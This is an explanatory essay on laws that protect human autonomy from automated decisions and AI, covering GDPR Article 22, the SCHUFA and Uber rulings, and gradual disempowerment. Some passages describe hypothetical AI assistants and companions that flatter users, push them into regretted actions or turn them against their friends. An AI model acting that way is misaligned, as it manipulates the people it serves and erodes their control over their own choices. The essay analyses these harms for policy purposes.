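# Regulating AI to protect human autonomy and prevent disempowerment

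## What does it mean to be disempowered by an AI system?

Laws that protect human autonomy from AI systems try to keep people in control of the decisions that matter to them. They include rights to challenge decisions made by software, duties to put a human in charge of a system, labour law for workplaces where software manages workers, and restrictions on manipulative chatbots. Researchers have also proposed rules against a more gradual loss of control, in which societies hand so much work and judgment to machines that people's votes and labour no longer give them much influence. The European Union has written some of the most detailed binding rules, and much of the debate is about whether they work.

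In a hypothetical case, a courier who delivers meals through an app opens it one Friday evening and reads that the company has suspended her account for "irregular activity". The message gives no details, the help page leads to a chat window that repeats the message, and there is no phone number. She has lost at least a weekend's income. She doesn't know what she did, whether a person ever looked at her file, or whom she would have to persuade.

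The suspension involved an automated decision system, which is software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Such a system doesn't have to use AI; a simple rule that closes any account after three late deliveries qualifies. If no human had a meaningful part in suspending her, the decision was solely automated. She lacks contestation, the chance to challenge a decision and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

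### What the courier has lost

Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own values and judgments and to act on them. Disempowerment is a person's or group's loss of effective control over decisions that matter to them. A courier, for example, may still form her own judgment about such a decision but have no way to influence it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides autonomy into parts, including authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence (understanding, planning, self-regulation) supports both. The courier has lost agency, whereas someone whom a chatbot has talked into a conspiracy theory has lost authenticity but may still have full agency. According to the report, researchers have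 not agreed on a definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, which makes effects on it hard to measure.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. The definition deliberately leaves out a person's circumstances, so even a prisoner can count as empowered if she sees her situation clearly and acts from her own values. This suits the study of chat transcripts, the purpose it was designed for. But by this standard the courier counts as empowered as long as she understands that she is stuck, so legislators need to consider people's circumstances as well.

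*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits the courier better. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. If three rival apps operate in the courier's city, she has lost control of one account but kept control of her livelihood, whereas if there is only one app, she may have lost control of both.

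Disempowerment is easy to confuse with other complaints about AI, such as harm. A courier who freely takes a dangerous shortcut and breaks her wrist is harmed but still in control. Conversely, *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, even if the person ends up happy; otherwise there would be no reason to free a contented slave. "No reward" is probably too strong, since people give up some control for money whenever they take a job. But the slave example does show that a person can be happy and still have lost something.

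Disempowerment also differs from unfairness. Suppose the courier was correctly suspended because her cousin had been riding on her account, which the rules forbid, and the software treats everyone who does this the same way. The decision is accurate and even-handed, so an audit for errors and bias would find nothing wrong. But she still had no way to learn the reason, explain that her cousin was covering for her during a hospital visit, or ask for a lighter penalty.

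Disempowerment is also different from a loss of privacy. An app that records her location on her day off invades her privacy even if nobody ever uses the record. The suspension would be just as hard to fight if it were based only on delivery times she knew the company kept.

Of the concepts close to disempowerment, loss of skill is the hardest to separate from it, because it sometimes leads to disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered when they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Chin and colleagues suggest that delegation is harmless when the delegate is reliable and the lost skill matters only in limited contexts. They cite an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the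 assistant. Whether they lost any control depends on what they needed fractions for and whether the assistant would normally be available. Our courier lets the app plan her route every day, but she can ignore its suggestions and she arrives where she meant to go, so it would be odd to call her disempowered for relying on it.

### Who loses control, and who gains it

It matters who gains from disempowerment, because a law has to apply to somebody. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes two senses of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. An honourable basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent to it and it serves their careers and wellbeing. Bales calls illegitimate power over another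 person domination, and in domination one party's gain is always another's loss. But people can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. Bales was writing about AI takeover, but the distinction also applies to banks and employers.

The courier cannot influence the decision to suspend her, and the same is true of someone who is refused a loan or whose benefit is stopped. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a loan officer who tells an applicant, "There is nothing I can do". The applicant has lost control, and so has the officer, whose job is now only to announce the result. That control seems to have passed to the bank's management rather than to the program, as the paper concludes, because somebody at the bank chose the program and set the score below which it refuses, and could quickly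 change both. With a benefit claim, the control passes to the state. The exception is an institution that no longer understands its own system, where nobody has control. Reversing a decision is easy in principle, because someone only has to restore the account or approve the loan, but that does not undo the harm done in the meantime, such as the rent the courier missed.

Delivery apps choose couriers' jobs, set the price of each one and rate the result. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline work. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and the practice has spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning, care work and translation. Employees have always taken orders, so taking them from software is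 not disempowering in itself. The test is whether the workers agreed to the arrangement and whether it serves their interests. Where it fails that test, the company gains the discretion that the workers lose.

The company might disempower workers without using its power over them. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, being able to control someone illegitimately is enough to dominate them. A courier who accepts every badly paid job because the app could cut her off would be dominated in this sense, even if nobody has ever threatened her. She can escape this by leaving, if other work exists, and workers can bargain together for better terms. But if she leaves, she may lose years of good ratings. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on app-based work, gives people a right to take their ratings and reviews with them.

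An AI assistant, a program that converses with and advises its user, can cause a loss of control without giving orders. Suppose the courier asks one about her suspension. It agrees that the company is persecuting her and drafts a furious letter, which she sends and later regrets. Sharma and colleagues, who measured how often real chatbot conversations carry such risks, give a less dramatic example. Someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, but the comment doesn't reflect their actual position. Flattering or mistaken answers can harm users in these ways, and although the developer may gain customers or influence, often nobody clearly benefits.

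People can change their minds back if they notice the change, but Chin and colleagues point out that such a drift feels like an authentic change of preference. It is unclear how long the effects last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research that follows users over time, and describes how hard it is to distinguish a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone makes decisions.

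Groups can also lose control. Couriers who could once stop a city's meal deliveries by striking lose that power if machines do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole, as AI replaces people's participation in the economy, culture and the state. Experts disagree about who would gain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagines people delegating decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, whose owners would gain the influence. Another expects people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents, which would leave no one in particular in control. These scenarios call for different laws, because competition rules might help with two dominant companies but would do little about a network of agents that nobody controls.

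*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of this kind as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. Dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. By that test, the collective losses so far look reversible. But reversal is also most in doubt for collective losses, because people would use strikes, votes and lawsuits to win back their influence, and these are also what they stand to lose.

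### Systems that decide, recommend or act

The system decides if the app closes the courier's account by itself, but only recommends if the app puts her name on a list and an employee closes the account. The employee then provides human oversight, which means that a person monitors a system and can disregard, override or stop it.

In practice the two can be very hard to tell apart. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An employee with two hundred names to clear before lunch is in a similar position, since each correction takes time.

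*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs drive how quickly this happens. A check at launch that no single answer can do much harm therefore measures a risk that will change with use. The Platform Work Directive addresses this problem by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't escape its rules by hiring someone to approve the system's decisions.

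An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The delivery company might tell one to reduce fraud, and the agent could search the delivery records, write to couriers and close accounts without a manager choosing any of those steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale of five roles for an AI system: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant contributes substantively, but only when a human calls on it. An expert leads the work, while the human offers guidance and feedback.

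Engineers call this the system's "autonomy", which is easily confused with human autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A system's autonomy in this sense doesn't determine how much autonomy a person has. The route planner runs without the courier's help, and she loses no control. The paper also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is roughly its capacity to act. An agent with powerful tools that must ask for approval at every step has a lot of agency but little autonomy. Lawmakers can therefore let a system keep its tools while requiring it to stop and ask for approval.

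### The main laws and instruments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software is AI. The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their position on an amending law, the data omnibus, for negotiations with the other EU institutions.

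The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring and some forms of manipulation. It also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and public benefits. These bring extra duties for the provider (the body that develops a system or places it on the market) and the deployer (the body that uses it). Other uses carry lighter transparency duties or none. An amending law, the AI omnibus, has changed parts of the Act since July 2026.

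The Platform Work Directive, a more specific law, also protects the courier, at least in principle. It requires a human being to make any decision to suspend an account, and the company must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. But a directive works through national laws, and all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for passing them, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. What the courier can demand on Friday evening therefore depends on the country she works in.

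The directive also supplies examples of most of the instruments that lawmakers use to protect people's control.

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Forbid a practice outright | Article 7 forbids platforms to process data on a courier's emotional state or private conversations |
| Individual rights | Let the affected person demand something | Article 11 lets the courier ask for an explanation and a review, with a written reply within two weeks |
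| Duties on firms | Oblige the firm to act without waiting for a complaint | Article 10 requires enough trained staff with the authority to override the software |
| Collective rights | Give a group a voice through its representatives | Article 13 requires consultation before a platform introduces such systems or changes them substantially |
| Structural limits | Cap how much an institution may hand over, or how much control one supplier may hold | An invented rule, outside the directive: a benefits office must keep enough staff to work without its software |

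Some provisions belong in more than one row. The requirement that a human make every suspension decision both imposes a duty on the company and bans one kind of solely automated decision.

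## When does a loss of control justify regulation?

People give up control over decisions all the time without anyone calling for a law. Airline passengers don't choose the route, and most patients take the dose their doctor prescribes. The case for regulating AI systems therefore needs more than the fact that people lose control to them. It runs roughly like this:

1. Some institutions use software in ways that leave people without effective control over decisions that matter to them.
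2. This wrongs those people or exposes them to serious harm, even if most of the decisions are correct.
3. They can't protect themselves by refusing, leaving or bargaining.
4. A legal rule would give them back some control without doing more harm than it prevents.
5. So lawmakers should regulate these uses.

The suspended courier is an example of the first premise, and few people would dispute it. People do disagree about whether a correct decision can wrong anyone, whether adults who accept automation need protection, and whether the usual remedies work.

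### Reasons to intervene

In *Binary Governance* (2019), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski sorts the reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions into three groups. Instrumental reasons concern consequences such as error and bias, dignitary reasons concern respect for the person, and justificatory reasons concern whether the grounds for a decision are legitimate. Audits and technical standards can reduce errors, but Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully meet concerns about dignity and justification. On the dignity argument, the company owed the courier a reason for her suspension and a chance to respond, even if the suspension was correct.

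Lending adds some support to this argument. As *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out, different scoring rules give the same applicant different scores, so a person may get a loan under one rule but not another. A refusal then partly reflects the lender's choice of rule, and it seems fair to ask the lender to defend that choice.

But dignity doesn't clearly favour human decision-makers. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) notes that a hurried official who dislikes an applicant may humiliate her more than an impersonal program would. Public bodies also make many decisions without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case.

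Non-domination, which Pettit equates with freedom, is a different kind of reason because it concerns the power behind a decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes domination as depending on other people's decisions when "you have no come-back". According to the entry's current version, making the master kinder doesn't help. One has to reduce either his unchecked power or his subjects' dependence on him. An independent appeal would check a delivery platform's power over couriers, and a rival app that accepts their old ratings would reduce their dependence on the platform.

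Philosophers disagree about when power counts as unchecked. Power is acceptable on a procedural account if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. A democratic account requires that the people subject to power control it themselves, at least indirectly. A delivery platform that publishes its rules for suspending couriers and has a program apply them identically to everyone might do fairly well on the procedural account, perhaps better than a firm whose supervisors are inconsistent. But if the platform can rewrite the rules overnight, the rules don't reliably control its power. Even stable rules aren't enough on the democratic account if the couriers have no say in them.

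A third reason is accountability. Binns (2017) argues that accountable decision-makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people affected, and that the justification should appeal to "public reason", roughly principles that citizens with different values could all accept. A lender that tells an applicant "the model predicts that you will default" would not meet this standard if the prediction relied on factors that applicants could reasonably reject. Publishing more information may not fix this. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both transparency and individual explanations create new relationships of dependence among the public, officials and AI experts.

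A loss of control matters less when people freely agree to it, but agreement means little when refusing would mean losing a job or a home. Wu argues that AI makes disclosure ineffective at protecting people in consumer lending, partly because the models keep adjusting to new data and borrowers can't see how they work. Some people can also refuse more easily than others. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' ability to avoid automated treatment, for instance by paying for human lawyers or getting human review of their social media posts. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) proposes limits on contracts that move disputes into automated adjudication. Without such limits, a firm could remove a right of appeal by adding a line to its terms of service.

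### Delegation and paternalism

People often choose to hand decisions to machines. John Stuart Mill described freedom as "pursuing our own good in our own way", and a person's way may include letting an app choose investments or draft letters. A lawmaker who overrides that choice for that person's own good is being paternalistic.

Isaiah Berlin warned that officials can deny coercing people by claiming to act on their "real" wishes. Forcing a gambler to stop may sometimes be good for him, but it is still force, even if officials claim that his true self wanted to stop. Laws that protect authenticity run this risk, because someone has to decide which of a user's wishes are really hers.

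This objection doesn't apply to much of the regulation of automated decisions, which protects people from employers, lenders and governments rather than from themselves. The courier didn't choose her suspension, and she wouldn't have to use a right to an explanation if she didn't want one.

Even when people delegate, the law can protect their control over the arrangement. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob has power over Andrea but doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and he must answer to her. A law that makes it easy to change an AI assistant's instructions, or to stop using it, would protect users' control in the same way.

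The objection still applies to bans and to rights that people can't waive. A borrower who would prefer a cheaper loan with no right of appeal loses that option. Defenders of such rights have to argue that protecting borrowers who would have had no real choice justifies this loss.

### When the human is worse

A law that takes a decision away from software usually gives it to a person, and people are often inconsistent and biased. Huq gives the example of US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines, a simple formula for setting punishments, were no longer binding, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall.

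Refusing to automate can also do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, under community pressure. The people who took over the search found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that human lives are too complex to reduce to data that institutions can count, so automating a decision may change its nature. For example, a caseworker might ask whether a family is coping, while a program counts missed appointments. This is a good reason not to compare humans and machines on error rates alone. But Solove and Matsumi concede that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, and experiments on human reviewers support this. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticises laws that rely on such reviewers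 as the main safeguard.

### A better machine or a right to contest it

Huq's defence of automation covers only decisions in which a state grants individuals a benefit or coerces them, and only high-volume predictions for which officials have plenty of past data. It excludes ethical judgments, and qualities such as job performance if nobody has a good measure of them. A right to a human decision has to mean that a person exercises judgment after the system has classified someone. If any human involvement were enough, every system would qualify, because people design every system and choose its data.

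Huq then asks whether that later judgment helps. The test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Giving everyone such an official might not reduce errors overall. Huq points out that due process promises an acceptable rate of error across all cases, not a correct result in each one, and that appeals can raise the rate. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and reviewers can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. In a later essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents getting their children's low but correct grades raised.

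Reviewing appeals could increase the total number of errors. Suppose a benefits office's software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A hundred people appeal, including 20 of those wrongly refused. The reviewer approves 18 of the 20, but also approves 20 of the 80 who don't qualify. The office now has 52 errors instead of 50, because 32 people are still wrongly refused and 20 have been wrongly approved.

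But the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. After the appeals, 32 people still go without money they should have, and 20 receive money they shouldn't. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the weighted total of errors has fallen from 100 to 84. Huq would answer that wrongful payments hurt people too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. So whether the appeals are worth having depends on who appeals, how good the reviewers are and how one weighs the two kinds of error.

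Instead, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. If a system ignores a relevant fact, the agency should correct the system for everybody, because correcting cases one at a time may delay the general fix.

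Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want individuals to have a right to challenge significant decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They treat this right as a core principle of the rule of law and argue that it should also cover private companies, which now make many such decisions at great speed and scale. Their designs for the right range from precise rules to flexible standards, and from procedural to substantive rights. For example, a fixed deadline for replying to a complaint would be a procedural rule, while a duty to reverse unfair refusals would be a substantive standard. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* finds that contestation has instrumental value because it can correct errors, and intrinsic value because it respects the dignity of the person who objects.

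The two proposals are more compatible than their titles suggest. To enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision, a person must know that a system judged her, have enough information to show that it is badly calibrated, and have somewhere to bring the claim. These are much of what she would need to contest the decision. Huq's evidence also applies more directly to officials who override a score at their own discretion than to people who bring new facts. The official in Taylor's case had information that the background check lacked.

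Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Machine* that individual challenges can also expose faults that affect many people. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such faults but doubts that they are a good way to repair them.

Huq's doubts about power are harder to answer. Individuals under pressure from a state or a large company are unlikely to correct the imbalance of power by filing separate appeals, and those with the least time and money will probably file the fewest. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes to address this with group rights to contest AI systems, so that each person doesn't bear the burden alone.

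Huq's argument from technical limits has held up less well. In 2020 it was reasonable to reserve ethical judgments for humans on the ground that machines couldn't make them. Language models can now discuss an applicant's reasons and write a detailed reply, so anyone who wants a human to hear an appeal increasingly needs a moral argument like Kaminski's.

### Criteria for intervention

These arguments suggest five criteria. Severity comes first, because every rule imposes burdens and dignity alone would justify too many rules, such as a right to a hearing about which song a music app plays next. Reversibility matters because an appeal can restore a closed account but not a missed course of medical treatment. The harder a decision is to undo, the stronger the case for safeguards before it takes effect.

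The considerations of exit and power come from the arguments about consent and domination. Exit has to be realistic for the people with the fewest options, since others may be able to buy their way out. Power is imbalanced when one side can change the terms or impose a penalty and the other can do little in response.

The last criterion is whether one system's errors repeat across many people. A flawed score can affect far more people than a clerk's bad habit, which is limited to that clerk's cases. If every bank buys the same score, the people it misjudges can't escape it by applying elsewhere. Repeated errors call for audits and corrections of the whole system, as Huq recommends, because individual appeals can help only the people who make them.

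No formula combines the five criteria. Severity and exit probably matter most in deciding whether to intervene, since a trivial or easily avoided loss rarely justifies a new rule. The other three matter more in choosing the kind of rule. Even when a case meets all five, regulation is justified only if it would work better than leaving things alone.

### Four cases

A driver who follows a navigation app usually risks a few wasted minutes. She can turn round, read the road signs or install another app, and the company can't punish her for ignoring it. The only argument for regulation here is that one mistake can send thousands of cars down the same narrow street. That mostly harms the residents, who never chose the app, so it is better treated as a traffic problem than as a loss of control by drivers. The answer changes if an employer makes the driver follow the app and docks her pay when she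 doesn't.

An automated dismissal is severe, since the worker can lose her income and sometimes her home. Reinstatement is possible but may come too late. She can avoid the system only by finding another job, the employer sets the terms, and the same program may judge workers at dozens of sites. The criteria clearly favour intervention, but they don't establish that software is the problem. In most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so a rule for automated dismissals alone would leave a human manager free to do the same. Someone worried about domination should want protection against both kinds of dismissal.

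Refusing a benefit is at least as severe for someone who depends on it, and she has no other government to apply to. Back payments can undo part of the damage, but they can't reverse an eviction. In Taylor's case, anyone who relied on the same background check could have repeated the error. Much of this was part of American law long before machine learning. Bellovin's *Contestability* points out that the law often requires governments to let people challenge their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. The criteria support both an audit of the system and an individual right to correct the facts, but they don't settle how much discretion the reviewer should have. If the law sets a strict income limit, a claimant can show that the office got her income wrong, but her other reasons can't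 legally change the result, however good they are.

An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, is the hardest of the four cases. The harm can range from none to grave, and it may or may not last. A user can delete the app in seconds, but losing it may be painful if it has become her closest confidant. The company can change the companion's personality or shut it down, and one change to the model can affect every user at once. But adults choose these products, and some benefit. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Users' approval doesn't settle whether to regulate, since they also tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations highly, but disregarding it entirely would be the paternalism that Berlin feared.

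Suppose two men talk to the same AI companion for four hours a night. One is a widower who has thought about it and prefers this to going out. The other has stopped answering his friends' calls because the companion keeps telling him they don't understand him. Only the second seems to have lost control of his life, but a regulator would probably have to read their conversations to tell the two men apart.

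## How do rights against automated decisions work, and where do they fail?

Loans and delivery accounts are easier to regulate than conversations with an AI companion because there is a definite decision to dispute. In the EU, the main right to dispute such decisions comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by three barristers, quotes Article 22 as giving people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree.

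The article prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. A person does not have to invoke it, although it sounds like a right that works that way. A delivery company that wants software to close accounts by itself therefore needs an exception from the start, even if no courier ever objects.

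### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 protects the suspended courier only if no human had a meaningful part in the decision. According to guidance from European regulators, an employee who clicks "confirm" on a list of names without looking at the files doesn't have a meaningful part.

The decision must also have a serious enough effect on the person. Suspending the courier stops her from working under her contract, so it easily qualifies. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. One badly paid delivery probably wouldn't qualify, but a ranking that gave her bad jobs for months might.

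If both conditions hold, the company has to rely on one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for many of these decisions because, as Boardman and Lölfing point out, it isn't valid if the person would lose out by refusing. The contract exception is more useful to companies, and the argument about it is over what counts as "necessary". A delivery platform needs some way to stop fraud, but it is less clear that it needs to do so without involving any employees.

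The company still has duties when an exception applies. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the courier express her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The courier could then explain why her cousin had used her account, and someone would have to consider her explanation.

The GDPR gives companies a month to respond to a request for human review, and longer for complex ones, which is a long time for someone who lives on weekly earnings. Article 22 also doesn't tell the reviewer what standard to apply. An employee who listens politely and then confirms that sharing an account breaks the rules may well have done everything the article requires.

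### The SCHUFA case

A company can try to avoid these rules by arguing that its software doesn't decide anything. The Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered that argument in a case about a refused loan.

A lender had refused a loan to the applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a private German company that collects data about consumers and predicts how likely they are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much weight it gave each one, saying these were trade secrets. She complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then challenged the authority in the administrative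 court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

SCHUFA argued that it only did preparatory work. It lends no money and has no contract with the people it scores, so any decision belonged to the lender. Nathan Genicot explains in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that, under this argument, people like OQ could not have enforced their GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have had to provide the information because its score would not have counted as a decision, and the lender could not have provided it because it had not calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

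On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA, which produced the scores, therefore needed its own exception to the ban on automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court thought only a national law could provide one, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide whether Germany's law on credit scores qualified.

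The ruling prevents two firms from avoiding Article 22 by dividing a decision so that neither appears to make it alone. It also requires the firm that has the explanation to provide it.

### What changes if the score counts for less

Whether a score counts as a decision now depends on what the lender does with it. If three banks buy the same score for the same applicant, it could count as a decision at one bank and not at another.

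The first bank refuses everyone who scores below 90%. Because the score determines whom the bank refuses, producing it is a decision, and the agency has to comply with Article 22.

At the second bank, a loan officer reads the score together with the applicant's payslips, rent and existing debts, and she often lends to people with low scores. Boardman and Lölfing conclude that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders don't rely on it heavily. The officer's own decision also falls outside it, as long as her involvement is real. If she refuses the loan, the applicant can still ask both firms for her personal data, but Article 22 gives her no right to contest the refusal.

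The third bank's software combines the score with the applicant's income and sends out refusals that no employee has seen. This is a solely automated decision by the bank, however little the score counts. The bank must explain its formula, but it can't explain the score itself. If the score makes up only a third of the result, the agency could argue that the bank doesn't draw strongly on it, which would bring back the gap in legal protection that worried the Court.

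EU consumer credit law partly fills these gaps. From November 2026, new rules give borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when their credit assessment *involves* automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. But the rules apply to consumer loans, so they don't cover the scoring of tenants and job applicants.

Boardman and Lölfing doubt the premise of the SCHUFA ruling because, in their experience, credit agencies usually tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors too. But contract terms are weak evidence of how lenders behave, and the Court had a national court's finding about what happens to applicants with low scores. Genicot's objection is harder to answer. An agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how each future buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests that the law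 could treat every credit score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes close, because it makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever a lender later does. The drawback is that agencies would have to explain many scores that never affected anyone.

### What counts as an explanation

SCHUFA left open how much a company has to explain, and the Court of Justice took up that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested she might not pay. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, had reached that result.

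The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of six months.

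An explanation like that lets her check whether the company has the right address and dates. She still doesn't learn why a recent move should make it harder to get a phone, which she would need to know to argue that the rule is unfair. And if any one of five changes would have reversed the result, the company can choose to mention only the one that sounds most reasonable.

The ruling also weakened the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

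Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes these have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must clearly explain to her the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

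This right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help the applicant whom the second bank's loan officer turned down. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it covers only AI systems on the Act's list, whereas the GDPR also covers simple rules. It also doesn't entitle anyone to have a decision changed. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 86 has little practical effect for now.

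### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for two ride-hailing companies have tested these rights in disputes very similar to the courier's. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes several of their claims, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on in 2023.

Four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud, and they argued that software alone had made the decision. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

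Uber had to prove that its reviewers did more than rubber-stamp the software's results. If the drivers had instead needed to prove rubber-stamping, they would probably have lost, because they could not see what the reviewers read or how long they spent on each case.

In a separate case, six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers brought a similar claim against Ola, an Indian competitor. The court ordered both companies to hand over specified data and provide meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

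These are the strongest results workers have obtained under Article 22, and they suggest that the right can work against a large company. But the drivers had to litigate from 2020 until the appeal rulings in 2023, which is too long for anyone who needs the account to earn a living.

### Looser and narrower models

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, reverse the default by allowing companies to let software make significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards. A company must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and arrange human intervention on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

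A borrower who is refused a loan in the UK therefore has roughly the same remedies as one in France, but she can't argue that the lender should never have automated the decision. This matters most when a person has no contract with the firm that assesses her and hasn't consented. For instance, a company that screens tenants for landlords may struggle to find an exception under the EU's Article 22, but in the UK it would usually need only safeguards and a lawful reason to use the data.

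The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Cloisters notes that the same phrase appeared in an earlier bill that did not pass. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, but Cloisters expects them to give it considerable weight.

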